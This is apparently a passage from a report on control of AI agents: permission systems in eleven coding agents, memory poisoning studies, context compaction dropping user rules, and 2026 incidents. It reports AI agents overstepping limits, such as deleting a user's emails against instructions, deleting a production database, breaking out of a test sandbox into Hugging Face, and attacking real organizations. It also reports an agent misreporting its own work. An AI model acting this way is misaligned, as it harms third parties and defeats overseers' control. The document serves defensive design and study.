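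Some newer designs give the router authority. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a trained model creates each sub-agent and chooses its goal, context, tools and budget. By choosing the tools, the model also sets the sub-agent's permissions. If a misleading email reached the model, the model might give the payment tool to a sub-agent that didn't need it. The relevant evidence for this kind of routing comes from the experiments with attacks on agents, where fixing the plan or the permissions in advance stopped many attacks.

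The firm can remove much of the authority from routing by moving the checks into the tools. In the program at the start of this section, the order check protects the payment only because it comes first. If `send_payment` itself refuses any payment without a matching order and any required approval, a model can choose the steps in any sequence, and a bad route leads to a refused payment and some wasted time. Claude Code's workflows follow this principle. According to Anthropic, sub-agents' tool calls go through the same permission checks as any others, even though Claude wrote the program that started them. In auto mode, the classifier also doesn't treat the program's instructions to a sub-agent as a request from the user, so Claude can't grant itself permission by writing it into the program.

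Even the choice between a cheap and an expensive model can affect security if the model will read text from outsiders. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, planted instructions often succeeded against an undefended GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. A router that sent suppliers' emails to the older model to save money would make a firm easier to attack, even though nobody had changed a permission. The firm could let the router pick any model for drafting replies, but fix the choice for any step that reads a supplier's email and can lead to a payment.

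## What surveys of deployed agents find

Many of the designs researchers have tested against attacks are prototypes. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven coding agents to learn how working products divide decisions between code and models.

### How the eleven-agent study worked

Four of the agents come from companies that make models: Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Gemini CLI from Google and Mistral Vibe from Mistral. The other seven are open-source projects: OpenHands, Aider, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes, Pi, OpenCode and OpenClaw. The researchers picked one version of each, usually a July 2026 release, and compared how it handles seven jobs, including permissions and the creation of sub-agents. An April edition of the study covered eight of the eleven, so for those they also compared the old and new source code.

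The survey's evidence is weakest for Claude Code. Anthropic doesn't publish the source code, so Barbaste and colleagues used a copy from March 2026 that had circulated publicly. Without a later copy to compare it with, they could trace changes in source code only for the other seven products. Anthropic has released many versions since March, which makes the copy a poor guide to the details of Claude Code today.

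The researchers didn't run the agents on a common set of tasks. Reading source code can show that a check exists and when it runs, but not how often it stops something harmful or blocks legitimate work. The researchers expect lists of features to go out of date within weeks and the basic designs to last longer.

### Four approaches to permissions

The products have similar loops but very different permission systems. In Codex, rules can include their own tests. This one lets the agent run `git status` without asking:

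```
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "status"],
    decision = "allow",
    match = [["git", "status", "--short"]],
    not_match = [["git", "push"]],
)
```

A Codex rule can allow a command, forbid it or prompt the user. It can also list examples of commands it should and shouldn't cover, which Codex checks when it loads the file. If `git push` is listed as a command the rule shouldn't cover and somebody mistakenly shortens the pattern to `git`, the check fails before the agent runs anything. Codex also has an operating-system sandbox. On Linux, it can make the file system read-only except for chosen folders and cut commands off from the network, which limits the damage a harmful command can do if it gets past the rules.

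OpenCode has no sandbox, but it parses each shell command. If the user chooses "always allow" for a command that begins with `git commit`, OpenCode looks up `git` in a dictionary of about 130 entries, which shows that the first two words identify the action. It then allows future commands that begin with `git commit`, but not every `git` command. A language model wrote the dictionary, so this is another case of code enforcing rules that a model drafted. OpenCode also works out which files a command would touch and asks the user about any outside the project folder.

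OpenCode allows most actions inside the project by default and has no list of dangerous commands. When two of its rules conflict, the later one applies, so a broad "allow" at the end of the file can override an earlier ban. This can't happen in Claude Code, where deny rules always take precedence.

Hermes has a "yolo" mode that approves everything except commands matching twelve banned patterns, which cover actions such as deleting the whole file system, formatting a disk and shutting down the machine. Hermes reads the yolo setting only when it starts, so a planted instruction can't switch the mode on later. The twelve patterns protect only the computer and wouldn't stop a payment. The building firm could make "never pay an account that is not on file" a ban that applies even in such a mode, since an owner who is tired of prompts may turn off the other checks.

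Pi's developers deliberately left out a sandbox, arguing in the documentation that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Pi's tools run with all of the user's permissions, and a user who wants a check has to install or write an extension. One example extension, about 80 lines long, prompts the user before running commands such as `sudo`, which runs a program with administrator rights. This is reasonable for users who read the documentation and run Pi inside a virtual machine, but anyone who skips the documentation gets almost no protection.

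Developers choose whether to build a sandbox, which takes thousands of lines of code, and large agent products don't always have their own. In April, the two largest products in the study by Barbaste and colleagues were also the two with their own sandboxes for Linux, macOS and Windows, so the researchers suspected that size explained the sandboxes. They dropped that explanation after adding Hermes and OpenCode, which are also large but have no sandbox of their own.

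The study also found that OpenCode's prompts warn the model that an edit will fail if the agent hasn't read the file first, but no code tracks which files the agent has read. Someone who reviewed the prompts without checking the source would wrongly conclude that OpenCode enforces this rule.

### How models direct sub-agents

Nine of the eleven products support sub-agents, although Pi does so only through an extension. In most of them, the main model decides when to delegate and writes the sub-agent's instructions, and it does this with an ordinary tool call. Code then limits what the sub-agent can do:

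| Product | Can a sub-agent start others? | How many run at once? | Which tools does it get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (March copy) | Yes | Several | A fixed list of 16 for workers |
| Codex | Yes, and code tracks the depth | Several | The parent's tools, filtered |
| Gemini CLI | No | One | Those listed in its definition |
| Mistral Vibe | No | One | Those of a single exploration profile |
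| Hermes | Not by default | Three by default | Only tools the parent has, minus six |
| OpenCode | Not by default | Several | Those its permission rules allow |

Hermes applies the delegation rule that Tallam proposed, so a sub-agent never gets a tool that the main agent lacks. By default, it also removes the sub-agent's tools for delegating further, contacting the user, changing memory and scheduling later work.

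OpenCode's sub-agents inherit only their parent's bans and its rules about outside folders. If the parent has to ask permission for an action that the sub-agent's own rules allow, the parent's model can avoid asking by delegating the job.

The list of 16 tools in Claude Code includes file editing and two tools for running shell commands, so it is less strict than it sounds. The permission checks on those commands matter more than the length of the list. In the March copy, the harness refused any request from a background sub-agent that would normally prompt the user.

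These limits matter more as the number of sub-agents grows. Soldani reports that Claude Code can delegate to up to a thousand copies of itself in one run. Codex can start one sub-agent for each row of a spreadsheet, while code caps how many run at once and requires every result to have the same format. For the building firm, forty rows would mean forty sub-agents, and code would make sure that none is skipped. Codex also has a setting that turns delegation off, allows it only when the user asks, or leaves the choice to the model. At the highest reasoning level, Codex delegates automatically.

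The products also differ in what decides when the work is finished. In Claude Code and Codex, the model decides. Gemini CLI's code stops the agent after five identical tool calls, and after thirty turns a model also checks periodically whether the agent is stuck. In Hermes, ordinary code can block an agent from finishing if the agent has edited code and has not since produced evidence of checking it. OpenHands offers a second model that reads the record of a finished run and either accepts the run or sends the agent back to work.

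Barbaste and colleagues also examined Omnigent, a program from the data company Databricks that directs other companies' coding agents. In its main example, a model hands out programming jobs, and its prompt tells it to have each piece of work reviewed by an agent from a different company than the one that wrote it. Code limits how many agents the model can start and how much damage they can do, but it doesn't check which company the reviewer comes from, so the model can break the review rule. A few lines of code comparing the two companies' names could enforce it.

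### Ninety days of changes

In April, every prompt in the study that mentioned committing code (saving a change to the project's history) included a rule against doing so unless the user asked. By July, Mistral had replaced this rule with instructions on how to commit, and OpenAI had dropped it from its newest Codex prompts, along with an instruction not to fix unrelated problems.

Barbaste and colleagues describe policy as moving out of prompts, where the model reads it, and into configuration, where the platform enforces it. For commits, their details show only that the rule left the prompt, without any enforcement replacing it. Codex briefly had a setting for how commits were credited, but by July nothing used it. The researchers think companies dropped such rules because models had learned the norms, but they didn't measure whether agents now make more unwanted commits. No prompt in the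 study lets an agent push code to a shared server on its own initiative.

Other changes did move rules into code. Mistral Vibe's planning mode used to rely on the prompt to keep the agent from changing files, but code now makes the plan the only file the agent can write. All four model makers' products now have read-only planning modes, up from two. Nine of the eleven products now have hooks, which let a customer's code run at set points in the loop and, in many of the products, block a tool call. Codex lets a company's administrators set limits that users and projects can't loosen. Claude Code has a similar feature called managed policy, which Soldani notes is the only layer of control there that a user can't turn off.

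In April, Barbaste and colleagues contrasted Claude Code, which had a model-based approval classifier, with Codex, which didn't. By July, within the same ninety days, Codex had one too. If its classifier times out or returns a malformed answer, code blocks the action.

Counting only the flagships understates how common model-based checks are. Hermes can optionally have a second model approve, deny or escalate a command. In OpenHands, the acting model rates the risk of its own action. OpenHands can combine this rating with ratings from pattern-matching code and use the highest, so the model can't lower the risk rating set by the code. In total, at least four of the eleven products give a model some part in approval, and all four also use rules in code.

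Companies are turning the limits they can state exactly into code and giving models some of the cases that used to go to the user. Both changes fit the rules-first position. The shorter prompts give some support to the position that control logic will shrink, but the code around the models grew. Codex grew from 621,000 lines to about 1.12 million in the ninety days, and Mistral Vibe grew by 77%. Much of the new code is for features such as voice and plugins, so these totals are a poor measure of control logic. Mini-SWE-Agent is a better example because its developers try to keep it as small as possible, and they still added a time limit and a cap on consecutive malformed requests.

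### Permission limits in 10,008 repositories

A product can offer strict permissions that few people use. Madatha looked for declared limits in 10,008 public GitHub repositories and found that only 31 of their 6,145 configuration files for coding agents (0.5%) declared what the agent was permitted to do. The same repositories contained 24,436 workflow files, which tell GitHub how to build and test the software automatically, and 33% of those declared permissions.

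Madatha calls the parser that searched for these declarations fragile and the result indicative. Six of the 37 apparent declarations it found in agent files were false. It may also have missed some, since agent files have no standard format for permissions. Even if it missed nine out of ten, the true share would be only about 5%, so parser errors alone probably don't explain the gap.

A bigger problem is that the two kinds of file serve different purposes. A workflow file has a standard place for permissions. Many agent files, such as Claude Code's `CLAUDE.md`, contain prose instructions, and nobody would expect to find an enforceable permission there. Madatha counted these files together with the settings files where Claude Code keeps permission rules.

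*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that some developers keep their agent settings in a separate repository, and others keep them only on their own computers. Permission rules seem to be common in personal settings and rare in shared projects, and many of the personal rules seem to loosen the limits, given how many Claude Code users have written rules to skip prompts.

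*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) includes an example of a project file that declares limits on the agent. The file lets Claude Code run shell commands and edit files, but blocks web searches, the download programs `curl` and `wget`, and access to the folder that holds the user's login keys. Its stated purpose is to block all web access, but no rule in it stops a short Python script from downloading a page. The sandbox, which the file also turns on, would have to stop the script.

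Madatha considers another finding more robust, that 10.1% of the configuration files were exact copies of files in other repositories. That percentage covers 30,581 files, four-fifths of them workflow files and the rest agent files, so it doesn't show how often people copy agent files. Madatha, who proposes a tool to fill these gaps, also says the survey can't establish that missing declarations cause incidents.

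In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested one 278-word prose rules file with Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode on small programming projects. Two of the rules conflicted with the tasks. Three of the agents followed the task, and one followed the rule. The file also reduced Codex's score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%. Dhuri also meant to test whether the file would keep agents from crossing network boundaries, but a mistake in the test script left an enforcing gate in place, so that question is still open.

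### Policy engines outside the agent

Companies can also buy a checkpoint that works with any agent. In March 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, released one called Policy, part of its Bedrock AgentCore service for running agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts agents' requests to tools and checks each one against the customer's rules. The rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions, and a security team can change them without touching the agent's code.

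The gateway blocks everything by default, so the building firm could permit payments only to listed accounts. AWS describes the gateway as a checkpoint the model can't get around, but adds that enforcement covers the tool traffic that goes through it. So the firm would have to keep the bank password where only the gateway's payment tool could use it.

Customers can write rules in ordinary English, and AWS software converts them to Cedar. This makes rules easier to write, but the owner still needs to read the result. For example, "Ask me about large payments" doesn't specify an amount, and the software might set a different one than the owner would.

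Models have started to enter this engine too. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes rules that use scores from Amazon's guardrails, which check text for problems such as harmful content. The guardrail returns a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and the rule compares it with a threshold. If a high score means danger, the firm could write:

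$$\text{allow the payment} \iff (\text{account is listed}) \land (s < 0.5)$$

With this rule, the guardrail can only block payments that the account check would have allowed. If the firm left out the account check, a low score alone would release a payment to anyone. The two versions look similar in a policy file, and code evaluates both, but only the first guarantees that money goes to a listed account.

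These rules increasingly use outside judgments. *Check Point announces integration with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (Gibson, 2026) reported on December 4 that customers could now add guardrails from other companies, including the security firm Check Point. Three days earlier, AWS had announced a preview of a separate service, Greenlight. *AWS re:Invent* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as a way to keep agents within limits that a company writes in plain language and the agent can't change.

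## Who writes the records and memories an agent keeps

Limits that an agent must not change have to be kept in storage it can't write to. Agents also store logs, memories and control state, which need different protection. A log records what happened. Memories are notes that shape later sessions. Control state is the permissions, schedules and settings that the harness acts on directly.

Suppose an email tells the building firm's invoice agent that the timber merchant has changed banks. The agent could store this news in any of three places:

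| Stored in | Entry | What can go wrong if the model writes it freely |
|---|---|---|
| The log | "March 3: received an email with a new account for the timber merchant" | The model leaves out the email, or records an approval the owner never gave |
| Memory | "The timber merchant has changed banks" | A stranger's claim becomes background knowledge in later sessions |
| Control state | The new account number in the payee list | The harness pays the new account, because its checks rely on that list |

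The log entry is true even if the email is fraudulent. The memory could mislead the model, but the rule about accounts on file would still block the payment. That rule doesn't help if the payee list itself is wrong, as it was after 7 of the 40 runs in Alhindi's test.

The payee list therefore needs the strictest protection, which includes having the owner confirm every change. Codex also protects its own control state. According to Barbaste and colleagues, its sandbox keeps the `.codex` folder read-only even when the agent may write to the folder that contains it.

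### Logs, checkpoints and replay

Every tool call and result already passes through the harness, so code can log them all without judging which ones matter. A log written by the model is only the model's account of its own work, and that account can be wrong. In the competition that led to Bernstein, one agent reported 40 code changes but had made two.

The safest kind is an append-only log, in which software can add entries but never change or delete them. OpenHands stores each session as a series of events in a lasting log. With such a log, code can rebuild the session at any point by processing the events in order. If $S_n$ is the state after event $e_n$, then

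$$S_n = f(S_{n-1}, e_n)$$

Here $f$ is ordinary code, so the same log always gives the same state. Recomputing the state from the log is called replay. Replay uses the model's recorded outputs, because the model might answer differently if called again, and it doesn't resend any payments. If the firm paid the wrong account in March, the owner could step through the log and find the email the agent read just before the payee list changed.

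A checkpoint is a saved state that the user can return to. OpenCode saves a copy of the project's files before the model starts to respond and at the start and end of each step, so a user can roll back the files and the conversation together. Mistral Vibe saves a copy once per user message. Pi stores each session as a tree, so going back to an earlier point starts a new branch and keeps the old one, but it doesn't restore the files.

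Rollback works only on what the harness controls. It can restore Monday's payee list but can't bring back a payment sent on Tuesday. A log also needs protection from the agent whose actions it records. Pi's session tree serves as an audit trail, but Pi's tools run with all of the user's permissions, so a shell command could presumably edit the tree.

### Memory needs someone to judge what is worth keeping

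A complete log soon becomes too long for a model to read at the start of each session, so somebody has to decide what to carry forward. For example, "We close for two weeks in August" may be the only sentence worth keeping from a supplier's email that also mentions the weather. Code can sort emails by date or sender, but it can't identify which sentence will matter later. The owner could write the notes, but few would do so after every session.

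One way to avoid the judgment is to keep everything and search it. Hermes has a tool that searches past conversations by keyword, without using a model. This helps when the agent knows what to look for, but an agent planning August's payments might never think to search for "close".

Most products therefore give a model some part in writing or choosing memories. Barbaste and colleagues found four arrangements among their eleven coding agents.

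Codex gives the job to a separate agent. A background process extracts notes from recent sessions and removes secrets, and a sub-agent then merges the notes into memory files. The sub-agent runs in a sandbox with no network access and can write only to local files. These limits keep it from doing damage while it works, but they don't ensure that its notes are true. A note about the merchant's new bank could go into memory unchecked.

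In Gemini CLI, a sub-agent reads finished sessions and puts proposed memory additions in an inbox, and none take effect until the user accepts them. However, the main model can bypass this review by editing its memory files with its ordinary editing tools. The review also depends on the user reading the proposals, and approval fatigue could affect an inbox as easily as it affects permission prompts.

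In Hermes, Claude Code and OpenHands, the main model writes its own memories. Hermes limits them to two files of at most 2,200 and 1,375 characters, which a person can read in a few minutes. It loads a fixed copy at the start of each session, so a new note takes effect only in the next one. Claude Code keeps a folder of notes for each project. OpenHands tells the model to save lasting facts in `AGENTS.md`, the file that also holds people's instructions for the project.

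OpenClaw offers a plugin that runs a memory sub-agent just before each reply. With this plugin, a model also chooses which memories to bring into the conversation, so a harmless note could still cause trouble if the sub-agent recalls it at the wrong time.

### How often planted memories take hold

All these arrangements can store false information. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants text that an agent saves and acts on in later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email falsely stating that the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent that saves this preference might leak every invoice from then on, whereas one without memory might leak only one.

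Yang and colleagues measured how often such attacks work, as did Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* and Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) in *Hidden in Memory*:

| What the researchers tested | Planted memory stored | Effect in later sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes (Dash and colleagues) | 67% | 65% of stored memories |
| OpenClaw (Dash and colleagues) | 34% | 17% of stored memories |
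| Five memory systems (Yang and colleagues) | 61–99% | 15–46% of runs |
| The same five, with attacks tuned to each (Yang and colleagues) | 77–100% | 30–71% of runs |
| Assistants with memory (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Up to 99.8%, with GPT-5.5 | 41–74% of conversation tests, from start to finish |

*MemPoison* (2026) reported corruption rates of 55% to 67% for ten undefended agents. Text from tools and other agents did more damage than text from users.

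Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack gives an overall success rate of about 43% on Hermes and 5% on OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to design. Hermes saves memories more readily and loads them into every session, while OpenClaw, as they tested it, retrieved a memory only when the agent searched for it. The size limit on Hermes's memory may also have helped the attacker. When the file fills, a model condenses it, and text the attacker has repeated looks important enough to the model to keep.

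Both agents ran on the same model, gpt-oss-120b, and the choice of model matters a great deal. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of 200 false memories meant to change an agent's actions, while GPT-5.5 stored nearly all of them. Yet GPT-5.5 had resisted every planted instruction in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests. The attacks were different, but a model that resists planted instructions may still store false memories.

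Filters also have trouble with poisoned texts that read like ordinary facts. The best filter that Dash and colleagues tried caught only 42.5% of these, compared with 84% of poisoned texts that contained explicit commands. A statement such as "Our account number has changed" is sometimes true.

Planted memories can also spread. An agent that acts on one may save a note about what it did, and that note repeats the false information. With the tuned attacks, 37% to 63% of later sessions that retrieved planted material got at least some of it from entries written after the attack. Deleting the original note would leave these copies in place. Restoring a checkpoint from before the email would remove them, along with any useful notes made since. If code recorded the source of every memory, as Dash and colleagues recommend, the firm could look for the copies instead of restoring the checkpoint.

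The attack is weaker when the memory already holds many ordinary conversations. When Yang and colleagues first loaded each system with about 50 of them, the planted memory affected at most about 5% of later tasks, though even that rate is a concern if an affected task is a payment.

### Compaction and lost rules

Long sessions create a similar problem even without an attacker. When a conversation nears the limit of how much text a model can take in, many harnesses have a model summarize it, then continue from the summary. Engineers call this compaction, and seven of the eleven products do it automatically at a set length. For the invoice agent, the summary might be "Paid 23 of 40 invoices; the roofing supplier is next". If the owner typed "ask me before paying anyone new" at the start of the session and the summary leaves that out, the model no longer has the rule.

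This apparently happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence safety lab. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and Yue wrote that the agent then lost the instruction. It started deleting emails. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer hosting it to kill its processes.

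Accounts of the damage differ. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) and Windows Central both report that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only that the agent attempted to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop. A conference speaker quoted in Ahmed's *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026) said the agent deleted the entire inbox, which the other accounts don't support.

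The explanation also rests on Yue's account. Yue had earlier removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files and thought one might have remained. Losing the first instruction also wouldn't explain why the later commands to stop failed. A stop command sent as a chat message is just another request to the model unless the harness treats it as a signal to end the loop. Afterward, the agent reported that it had saved a "hard rule" in its memory to get approval before acting. A saved rule can survive compaction, but the model may still not follow it.

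*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the case with gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email without approval before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the rule requiring approval. When the user repeated the rule after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 sessions. In wider tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such rules on average. Storing the rules separately and adding them back after compaction preserved more than 90%.

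Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found the same pattern with seven models. Agents broke no rules while the full conversation was available, but they broke a rule in 30% of attempts after one compaction. They most often broke rules particular to one organization, such as a spending limit. They broke general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's Social Security number, much less often because the models mostly followed those without being told. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the user had typed the rule into the conversation, but caused no increase when the same rule was in the system message, a block of standing instructions that harnesses usually preserve.

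Summaries seem to lose rules because they are written to let the work continue. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions. The summaries dropped 6% of the user's requirements for what to build, but about 36% of instructions on how to work or what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a lost requirement by rereading its files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

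The loss varied widely between models. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted 2.7 of the three on average, GPT-5.4's omitted 1.8 and Claude Opus 4.6's omitted 0.5. The summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints. The number of missing rules also rose from about one after the first compaction to about two by the tenth, because each summary drew on the previous one. Better summarizers should reduce the problem, and these models are no longer the newest. A harness can avoid the problem for any rule it has stored by copying the rule instead of summarizing it.

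### Replaying the rules exactly

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, tested whether rules reach the model at all, separately from whether the model obeys them. The study used records of real agent runs, with 1,672 decision points from customer-service tasks and 324 from coding tasks. It added a rule to each history and then simulated increasing pressure on the space in the model's context:

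$$\rho = \frac{\text{length of the ordinary material}}{\text{space available for it}}$$

Above $\rho = 1$, the material no longer fits. When the rule was in protected system text, it survived at every level tested. When it was an early message in the ordinary history, its survival depended on how the harness shortened that history:

| How the harness shortens the history | Rule survives at $\rho = 0.5$ | At $\rho = 1$ | At $\rho = 2$ |
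|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, fixed number of messages | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| AutoGen, beginning and end only | 43% | 15% | 1% |
| AutoGen, fixed number of tokens | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, dropping older events | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, summarizing | 100% | 0% | 0% |

AutoGen is a toolkit for building agents. The pressure in this test was artificial, since $\rho$ never exceeded about 0.11 in the original runs. The table therefore shows what happens when space runs out, but not how often this happens.

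The remedy is simple. Before each call to the model, code selects the active rules, meaning those that could apply to the task, and copies them word for word into a reserved part of the context. It first checks that they all fit. If $A$ is the set of active rules and $B$ is the reserved space, the harness calls the model only if

$$\sum_{r \in A} \text{length}(r) \le B$$

If the rules don't fit, the harness stops and can then split the task, find more space or ask a person. In 25 of 48 test cases, replay without the check went ahead with some rules missing. With the check, the harness stopped in those 25 cases and went ahead in the other 23 with every rule in place. Santos-Grueiro also proposed a more elaborate design, but it was no safer in this test and stopped slightly more often.

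A missing rule doesn't always lead to a forbidden action. In Santos-Grueiro's test of behavior, 20 of 90 runs had a missing or damaged rule, yet no agent proposed anything forbidden. The requests were neutral, and the tool descriptions still contained hints about the rules. Chen's agents received requests that they could fulfill only by breaking the rule. An invoice agent is closer to Chen's case, because nearly every email it reads is a request for money.

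Exact replay makes sure the model receives the rule, but the model can still ignore it, as the 13 sessions in Wang and colleagues' inbox test show. The owner's $2,000 limit therefore still belongs in the rule table. Replay is more useful for instructions that code can't check, such as "be patient with suppliers who have just had a flood".

Code can also enforce approval for changes to stored records. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) describes a homemade assistant whose model can only queue a change, such as a new entry in a spending log. Code holds the change until the user approves it. The approval lasts at most ten minutes and covers only that change, byte for byte. The harness treats every tool as able to write unless its description marks it as read-only, so a missing label causes an unnecessary approval prompt instead of an unapproved change. Scheduled changes run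 entirely in code.

Lambert argues that this would have stopped Yue's agent, and it probably would have, because the hold doesn't depend on what the model remembers. However, the model can't change anything while the user is away. That would be a minor inconvenience for the building firm, whose payee list probably changes only a few times a year. The firm could still let the model write its own notes about suppliers, as long as no payment check relies on them.

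## How the boundary has failed in practice

Lambert gives two examples of damage that an approval step in code could have prevented. One is Yue's email agent. The other is a coding agent that deleted a company's production database, the live one its business ran on, in April 2026. Yue's agent apparently lost an instruction, whereas the coding agent had a power to delete that its job probably didn't require. A repair for one of these problems might do nothing for the other, so it helps to sort failures by what gave way:

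| What gave way | What it would look like at the building firm |
|---|---|
| The agent had too much authority | The invoice agent can delete the purchase orders, though it only needs to read them |
| The enforcement code was faulty | The payment tool should refuse unknown accounts, but a bug lets some through |
| Nobody had connected the enforcement | A rehearsal with pretend money runs on the real bank account |
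| The agent worked around a restriction | After a refusal, the agent looks for another way to get the supplier paid |
| The agent could change its own limits | The agent can edit the file that contains its $2,000 limit |

Agents also do damage when people approve their requests without reading them or when a rule is lost from the context of a long conversation. Those failures, and crashes of the control plane itself, need other fixes.

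### Authority drawn too wide

A company's founder said that an agent in Cursor, a coding tool, had deleted the company's database and all its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. The agent was running on a Claude Opus model. Live Science reported that the deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to step in.

Lambert's repair, which holds every change until the user confirms it, would have stopped this deletion only if the agent had no other route to the cloud provider. If the agent could run shell commands and find a password for the provider, it could have made the same call without the user's confirmation. A password that let the agent read and add records but not delete them would have been safer. The company could also have kept its backups under a separate account, so that no single call could delete both the data and the backups.

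The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a more elaborate case in July 2026. In a cybersecurity challenge, agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, as is common in such tests.

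In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but concluded that several cases came close, and that harm was avoided because people were alert, with no technical barrier in place had they missed it.

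The sandbox kept the agents separate from AISI's other systems throughout, and no agent escaped or tried to. The sandbox didn't restrict what they did on the internet, because AISI had given them internet access. The agents' instructions didn't forbid these actions either. AISI says it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction.

The count of 19 actions overstates the evidence, because Mythos 5 took 17 of them and most came from one long effort by one agent. The count of runs in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) is more useful. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. Even these runs weren't fully independent, because some agents used accounts that an earlier one had left for them.

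The activity began on July 25, and AISI noticed it on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its systems. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It is now adding to these tests the detailed network controls that its other tests already had, along with monitoring that can block an out-of-scope action as it happens. Staff must also justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. In a follow-up, AISI (2026) wrote that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

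Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, distinguishes authority failures like AISI's from containment failures, in which an agent defeats a control. Bhushan's remedy for authority failures, like Tallam's delegation rule, is to narrow authority each time a task passes from a person to an agent and from the agent to a tool. This works only if someone first writes down what the task requires. AISI's agents needed some software downloads, and a service that supplied only those would have been enough. It would also have made the test less realistic, since a human attacker can use the whole internet. OpenAI used such a service in its own tests, and its agents escaped through it.

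### Faulty enforcement code

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The agents had no direct internet access. They could install software only through a package service, a third-party program inside OpenAI's network that fetched packages from outside and kept copies. The service was therefore part of the boundary, and the agents found a previously unknown flaw in it and reached the internet.

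The agents were looking for the answers to the test and guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of its production systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to production credentials and some internal data. OpenAI (2026) had earlier reported that the agents also entered four accounts on other companies' services, using credentials they found online. OpenAI's customers were unaffected. Alhindi notes that the agents did have limits, and that those limits failed.

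OpenAI had two earlier chances to prevent this. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff let the run continue. On July 4, the package service went down under the agents' heavy use, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, removed a credential all the agents shared, blocked the route the agents had used and told the vendor. The tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents were exploiting a different flaw in the same service.

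The responders had fixed a known flaw, but as Anderson would have recognized, nobody knew how many others were left in a large program that OpenAI hadn't written. The package service also let agents leave messages for one another, which OpenAI hadn't intended, so agents in separate runs could build on each other's discoveries. A check of the whole team, like Alhindi's, would have caught this only if somebody had recorded that agents could write to the service as well as read from it.

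After the break-in, OpenAI at first cut off all outbound network access from this research environment, and it later removed the package service. It now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines and enforces the network limits at both the sandbox and the surrounding cluster, so that one faulty component shouldn't be enough to open a way out. OpenAI acknowledged that its first strict controls slowed research.

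OpenAI now also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. In June, the run could continue unless staff had a reason to stop it. The alerts come from monitors that examine the models' reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

### Enforcement that nobody connected

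Anthropic's most serious incidents of the year had a simpler cause, a misconfigured test environment. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was connected to the real internet. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public site, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

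There was no boundary for the models to defeat. The false description may have made things worse, since a model that mistakes its target for a simulation has little reason to hold back. The same outside partner had built all four tests. Anthropic notified the affected organizations.

A simple check in code can catch this kind of mistake. Before each run, the harness could try to reach an outside address and cancel the run if it got an answer. Before a rehearsal, the building firm could similarly check that the payment tool is connected to a test account.

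An expert quoted by Scientific American thinks the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI share a failure to monitor the agents. This fits AISI, which had no monitoring designed for the test. It fits OpenAI less well, because an alarm went off there in June and the staff let the run continue. Monitoring prevents harm only if a person or code stops the agent when the alarm sounds.

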